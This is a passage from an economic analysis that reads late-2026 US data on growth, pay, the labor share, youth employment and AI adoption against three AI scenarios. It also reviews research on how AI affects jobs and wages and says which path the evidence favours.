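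Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from company spending instead of bond prices. The largest technology firms are investing so much that they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so their spending reflects what they expect. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI could add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030, and they expect long-run growth of about 7 percent a year. Yet they find that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the range of possible outcomes is so wide. Their method assumes that the firms are right about their prospects and that wages adjust without friction, so it provides little evidence about who gains.

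The third explanation, which Kung, Paron and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh give in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy and most spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The observed fall of about 0.09 points in ten-year yields after a release would then require only about 0.013 points of extra growth. They warn that Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. The effect would also be weaker on the path of impoverishment, because much federal revenue comes from taxes on pay.

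Expected inequality can also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Because all households then compete to save, bonds must pay more to attract buyers. One-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. The return on capital falls below the interest rate because people accept a lower return in exchange for a larger claim on AI later. Using interest rates to estimate the return on capital would therefore make capital look scarcer than it is.

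Yield movements around model releases may bear on who gains from AI. Andrews and Farboodi report that a related study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, making more people richer. Other readings are possible, and the number of releases is small.

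Long-term real interest rates are more informative about the speed of change when they are high than when they are low. A rise to 8 or 10 percent with stable government finances would be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary, but that could be a boom, a catastrophe or a scramble for wealth. Low rates are much weaker evidence, because they fit a future without transformative AI, a boom with concentrated gains, or a slump in demand.

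### Why to watch the inputs first

Most of the indicators in the table describe results, and the results may look alike for some time. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 values for AI's reach and its diffusion, and both then follow S-shaped curves that rise slowly at first. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work done with AI:

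| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

By the start of 2028, AI does more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. But in the model's equations, which leave out unemployment, the average wage is then only 0.3 to 0.9 percent above the no-AI path in all three scenarios. Real wages often move by more than that in a year for other reasons. Wage data would therefore do little to distinguish the scenarios until 2028 or 2029, when the extreme one is already well under way.

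The share of work done with AI shows which scenario is unfolding, but whether workers gain depends on the saving per task, the automation share, the number of new tasks and the supply of capital. The saving per task is worth tracking now because the scenarios already differ on it, with mid-2026 values of 26, 30 and 36 percent of a task's cost. These values are based on field trials and firms at the frontier of AI use. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude implies about 80 percent. If the lowest figure is right, AI is closer to so-so automation, and wages are more likely to fall. Trials that timed the same tasks with and without AI, including the time spent checking the results, could narrow this range before wages change.

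The automation share is quicker to track, because AI companies can see whether customers hand over whole tasks or work through them with the AI. The model's starting value reflects only Anthropic's customers, so comparable figures from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would be useful.

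## Reading the indicators in late 2026

Wage figures probably can't distinguish the two paths before 2028, but they show how American workers are doing as AI use spreads. The economy is growing quickly, few people are unemployed, and pay is barely keeping up with prices.

The table compares the newest readings with their usual range. The growth figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports productivity, hourly compensation and the labor share in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and unemployment by education in *The Employment Situation* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reproduces the agency's headline figures for November. The data on recent graduates come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, real bond yields from the Treasury, and electricity prices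 from the Energy Information Administration. The last three sets of figures date from 2025, so they predate most of the past year's progress in AI.

| Indicator | Reading | Period | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, annual rate | 4.3% | Q3 2026 | Between about 0 and 4% a quarter since early 2025 |
| Output per hour, over a year | +2.1% | Q3 2026 | 1.5% a year in 2007–2019; 2.2% since 1947 |
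| Labor share, nonfarm business | 53.0% | Q3 2026 | Mostly 54–57% since 2010 |
| Real hourly compensation, over a year | +1.0% | Q3 2026 | +2.2% in 2024; +1.4% in 2025 |
| Real median weekly earnings, over a year | About −1.4% | Q3 2026 | Under 0.5% a year since 1979 |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | November 2026 | 4.1–4.3% from March to October |
| Unemployment, degree holders aged 25 and over | 2.6% | October 2026 | About 2% in 2019; 5% in 2010 |
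| Unemployment, graduates aged 22–27 | 5–6% | 2025 | Below the overall rate in most years before 2019 |
| Labor force participation | 61.8% | November 2026 | 62.6% in early 2025 |
| 30-year real interest rate | About 2.6% | End of 2025 | Around 1% in the 2010s; nearly 4% in 2000 |
| Household electricity price, over a year | About +5% | 2025 | A little over 1% a year in the 2010s |
| Top tenth's share of consumer spending | About 49% | Mid-2025 | About 36% in the mid-1990s |

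### Output and pay

Investment drove most of the acceleration in the third quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision from an initial 3.4 percent to consumer spending, software and the construction of AI facilities. Real gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by adding up what people and firms earn, grew 4.4 percent, so the strong quarter is probably not a statistical accident. But it is only one quarter, and growth in the previous quarter was 2.2 percent.

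Productivity, measured as output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter but only 2.1 percent over the full year, after 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Growth has slowed a little while AI use has spread. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The productivity figures came out before the GDP revision, so the update due on December 8 will probably be higher.

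The labor share is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026), so AI can't have caused most of it. The third quarter's 53.0 percent is higher than the 52.8 percent the agency first reported for the second quarter, but this does not mean the share has begun to recover, because the agency has since revised its data back to 2021.

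The wage identity gives a rough estimate of how fast the labor share is falling. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year and real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent, so workers received about half of the gain. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the labor share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. At that pace it would fall about 2 points by the start of 2030, compared with 0.6 in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario and 3.9 in their substantial one. Part of that fall would probably have happened without AI, because the share was already declining.

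#### Three measures of pay

Real pay is rising by one official measure and falling by another. Real hourly compensation is up 1.0 percent. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that average hourly earnings rose only 3.0 percent in the year to November, while prices rose about 3.7 percent. Compensation includes benefits, bonuses and payments in company shares, most of which hourly earnings leave out. If bonuses and share awards account for much of the gap, well-paid employees are receiving most of the gain.

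Median pay is weaker still. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median weekly earnings of full-time workers at $1,239 in the third quarter of 2026, up 2 percent from the $1,215 it had reported a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), while consumer prices rose about 3.5 percent. The agency has updated its seasonal adjustments since the 2025 report, which could change the result slightly. In the second quarter of 2026, the median was up 4.6 percent over the year and prices 3.9 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers*, 2026). A swing that large in three months is mostly noise, and the two quarters together suggest that the typical full-time worker's real pay is roughly flat.

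The October jobs report allows a rough estimate of total real labor income per adult in the private sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of total weekly pay, which multiplies jobs, hours and hourly earnings, rose 4.5 percent in a year, from 204.2 to 213.3. Consumer prices rose 3.8 percent by the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, leaving a real gain of 0.6 percent. The adult population is growing at about that rate, so real pay per adult hardly changed. The broader compensation figures show a gain of about 0.6 percent per adult.

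Flat real pay is below the 1.67 percent yearly growth in real wages that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI. Inflation explains most of the gap. If prices had risen 2 percent, the Federal Reserve's target, the same nominal pay growth would have meant a normal year's growth in real wages.

### Jobs

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. This is less alarming than it looks, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it exceeds about 122,000 jobs, so the survey can't reliably distinguish a gain of 90,000 from a small loss. After revisions to September and October, employers added an average of about 47,000 jobs a month from September through November, which is slow but close to the previous year's average.

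Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want jobs have them. But a shortage of workers would normally push pay up, and pay growth has slowed, so demand for labor may be weakening along with supply. An aging population also lowers participation every year, with or without AI.

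In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers end up with higher unemployment than other workers. That has not happened. From August to October 2026, unemployment averaged 2.6 percent among people with a bachelor's degree and 4.2 percent among those with only a high school diploma, about the same gap as in 2019. Over those three months, the information industry, which includes software publishing and media, lost about 33,000 jobs, while professional and business services gained about 108,000.

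Manufacturing employment has grown by more than 100,000 since December 2025, and computer and electronics factories contributed to October's gain. Rainey credits AI investment for part of the growth. A boom that raises demand for people who build things fits the early years of all three scenarios, including the one in which office workers later lose out.

Finding a new job takes longer than it used to. People out of work for at least 27 weeks made up 27.6 percent of the unemployed in October, up from about a fifth in 2019. In addition, 4.8 million people were working part-time because they couldn't get full-time hours, 339,000 more than in September. Employers are laying off few people but also hiring few, which makes it harder for anyone looking for work, such as new graduates and displaced clerks.

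### What studies of AI and jobs have found

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, ranks occupations by how much of the work AI can do and tracks employment by age from late 2022, using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth, by 13 percent in the paper's August 2025 version and 16 percent in its November 2025 version. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by almost 20 percent from its 2022 peak.

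The comparison is between exposed and unexposed jobs at the same company in the same month, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm. Pandemic overhiring or higher interest rates would not by themselves produce the result. The method can't rule out another shock that hit only junior office jobs. Two further findings support the AI explanation. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work, while it held up in those where AI mostly assists workers. The pattern also remained when the economists excluded technology firms and computer occupations. Pay hardly changed, so firms adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

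The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole labor force and found almost no effect from AI. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had changed only about one percentage point faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did in the early years of the internet, and that much of the change had started in 2021, before the release. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI was steady, as was the share of unemployed people who came from them. Updates in the following months reached the same conclusion.

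These results are compatible, because a large effect on a small group can be too small to notice in a national total. About 8 percent of American workers are aged 22 to 25. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 16 percent decline in that group is about 400,000 jobs, or a quarter of one percent of all employment. A change that small could not be distinguished in Yale's index from the ordinary movement of people between jobs. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in March 2026. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in exposed occupations, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations had fallen by about 14 percent. That estimate was barely statistically significant.

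The most reassuring result comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. It compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers did not. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, and only 3 to 7 percent of that saving reached them as higher pay.

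Three differences explain most of the gap between the Danish and the American results. The Danish study measures what happened to people who already had jobs, while the American losses come from jobs that firms never filled. The Danish records end in 2024, when most firms used chatbots and few used AI agents that carry out whole tasks. Danish unions and employers also set much of the country's pay collectively, which slows wage changes. The Danish study is good evidence that early chatbots did little harm to established workers, but weak evidence about graduates in 2026.

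Call centers are the clearest case of a whole occupation shrinking. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the workforce through online profiles and job advertisements, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline, and 5.3 percent in almost three years is gradual. But the lower pay is what Korinek and colleagues' model predicts when displaced workers crowd into similar work.

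In February 2026 Barr judged that the research fit a future of gradual adoption without mass joblessness better than his two more disruptive scenarios, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). By July he considered it possible that AI would raise living standards broadly and also possible that it would widen inequality, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* (Barr, 2026).

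### How firms use AI

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In autumn 2023 about 4 percent did, and two years later about 10 percent. The bureau then broadened the question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share rose to around 18 percent by the turn of the year. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so figures from before and after the change can't be read as one trend. The survey also counts a firm with one AI user the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. No official statistic tracks diffusion as Korinek and colleagues define it.

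The Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Claude, gives the best public evidence on automation and augmentation. In its September 2025 edition, automation slightly exceeded augmentation in the chat product for the first time. By November 2025, augmentation led again, 52 percent to 45 percent. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use was automation. These customers matter more for jobs, because a firm that builds AI into its software usually wants a task done without a person. If such use grows faster than chat, the automation share for the whole economy will rise even if the share within each group stays the same.

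The saving per task is the least certain of the inputs. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, 16 experienced software developers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. METR warned that the follow-up probably understated the benefit, because some developers now refused to do tasks without AI. An 18 percent saving from late-2025 tools is uncomfortably close to so-so automation, though newer models have probably moved beyond it.

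### Capital, spending and prices

In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion over the year, mostly in data centers and chips, up from about $400 billion in 2025. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the capital stock has to be about 2.3 percent above the no-AI path by 2030 in the modest scenario and 14 percent above it in the substantial one. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output, so this means roughly $2.7 trillion and $16 trillion of extra capital, or about $0.8 trillion and $5 trillion a year if spread evenly from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. The four companies' plans come close to the modest scenario's yearly figure, although they include buildings abroad and some spending that would have happened anyway. The substantial scenario would need several times as much.

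Chip supply has responded quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from about sixfold in 2023 but still very fast for any kind of capital.

Corporate profits have grown quickly too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that, measured at an annual rate, they rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, together nearly 2 percent of GDP. The rise could reflect scarce capital, market power or an ordinary boom. The official estimate of the 2026 capital stock would help distinguish these explanations, but it won't appear until autumn 2027.

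Nothing so far resembles a demand shortfall. Private domestic spending, which is consumer spending plus business and housing investment, grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent after inflation in the third quarter. Prices are rising faster than the Federal Reserve wants, and Brown notes that strong growth gives it more room to raise interest rates. That is far from the trap Imas describes. In October, however, real consumer spending stalled and the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. That rate is still low compared with around 6 percent in the 2010s, so many households have little savings to fall back on if they lose pay.

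The official breakdown of spending by income is published too late to cover 2026, so the top tenth's share in the table is an estimate by Mark Zandi of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. He derived it from data on income, wealth and saving. Surveys that record what households buy give a much lower share.

Electricity prices rose about twice as fast as overall consumer prices in 2025, though the effect of data centers on them varies widely by region.

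### A reading for each hinge variable

Most of the variables have moved too little to distinguish the paths. For example, real median pay has fallen, but inflation alone could cause that. If a fall this early had a 40 percent chance on the path of impoverishment and a 30 percent chance on the path of broad gains, it would raise an analyst's probability of impoverishment from 50 to 57 percent.

| Hinge variable | Main evidence | Reading |
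|---|---|---|
| Total and median pay | Real pay per adult flat; median down one quarter after rising | Cannot yet tell |
| Demand for office work | Low unemployment among graduates over 25; professional services hiring | Points to broad gains |
| Re-employment and entry-level hiring | More long-term unemployment; fewer young hires in exposed jobs | Points to impoverishment |
| Supply of capital | Investment and profits both rising fast | Cannot yet tell |
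| Saving per task | Trials range from a loss to a large gain | Cannot yet tell |
| Automation or augmentation | Even in chat; mostly automation in business software | Cannot yet tell |
| New tasks | In Denmark, about 8 percent of surveyed workers had new tasks because of chatbots | Cannot yet tell |
| Spending and saving | Strong private demand; interest rates well above zero | Points to broad gains |
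| Prices of essentials relative to pay | Prices rising faster than hourly earnings; electricity faster still | Points to impoverishment |
| Ownership | The poorest half own 1.1 percent of company shares and funds | Points to impoverishment |
| Political response | No large transfer program, but no large loss of pay to offset | Cannot yet tell |

Workers with degrees and several years of experience are doing well while people trying to start the same careers are not, which is why the readings on office work and on entry-level hiring seem to conflict. If AI keeps complementing experience, today's beginners may recover once they gain some. If it is replacing junior workers first and then more senior ones, workers in their thirties in exposed jobs will be next. Payroll records by age would show that before the national unemployment rate did.
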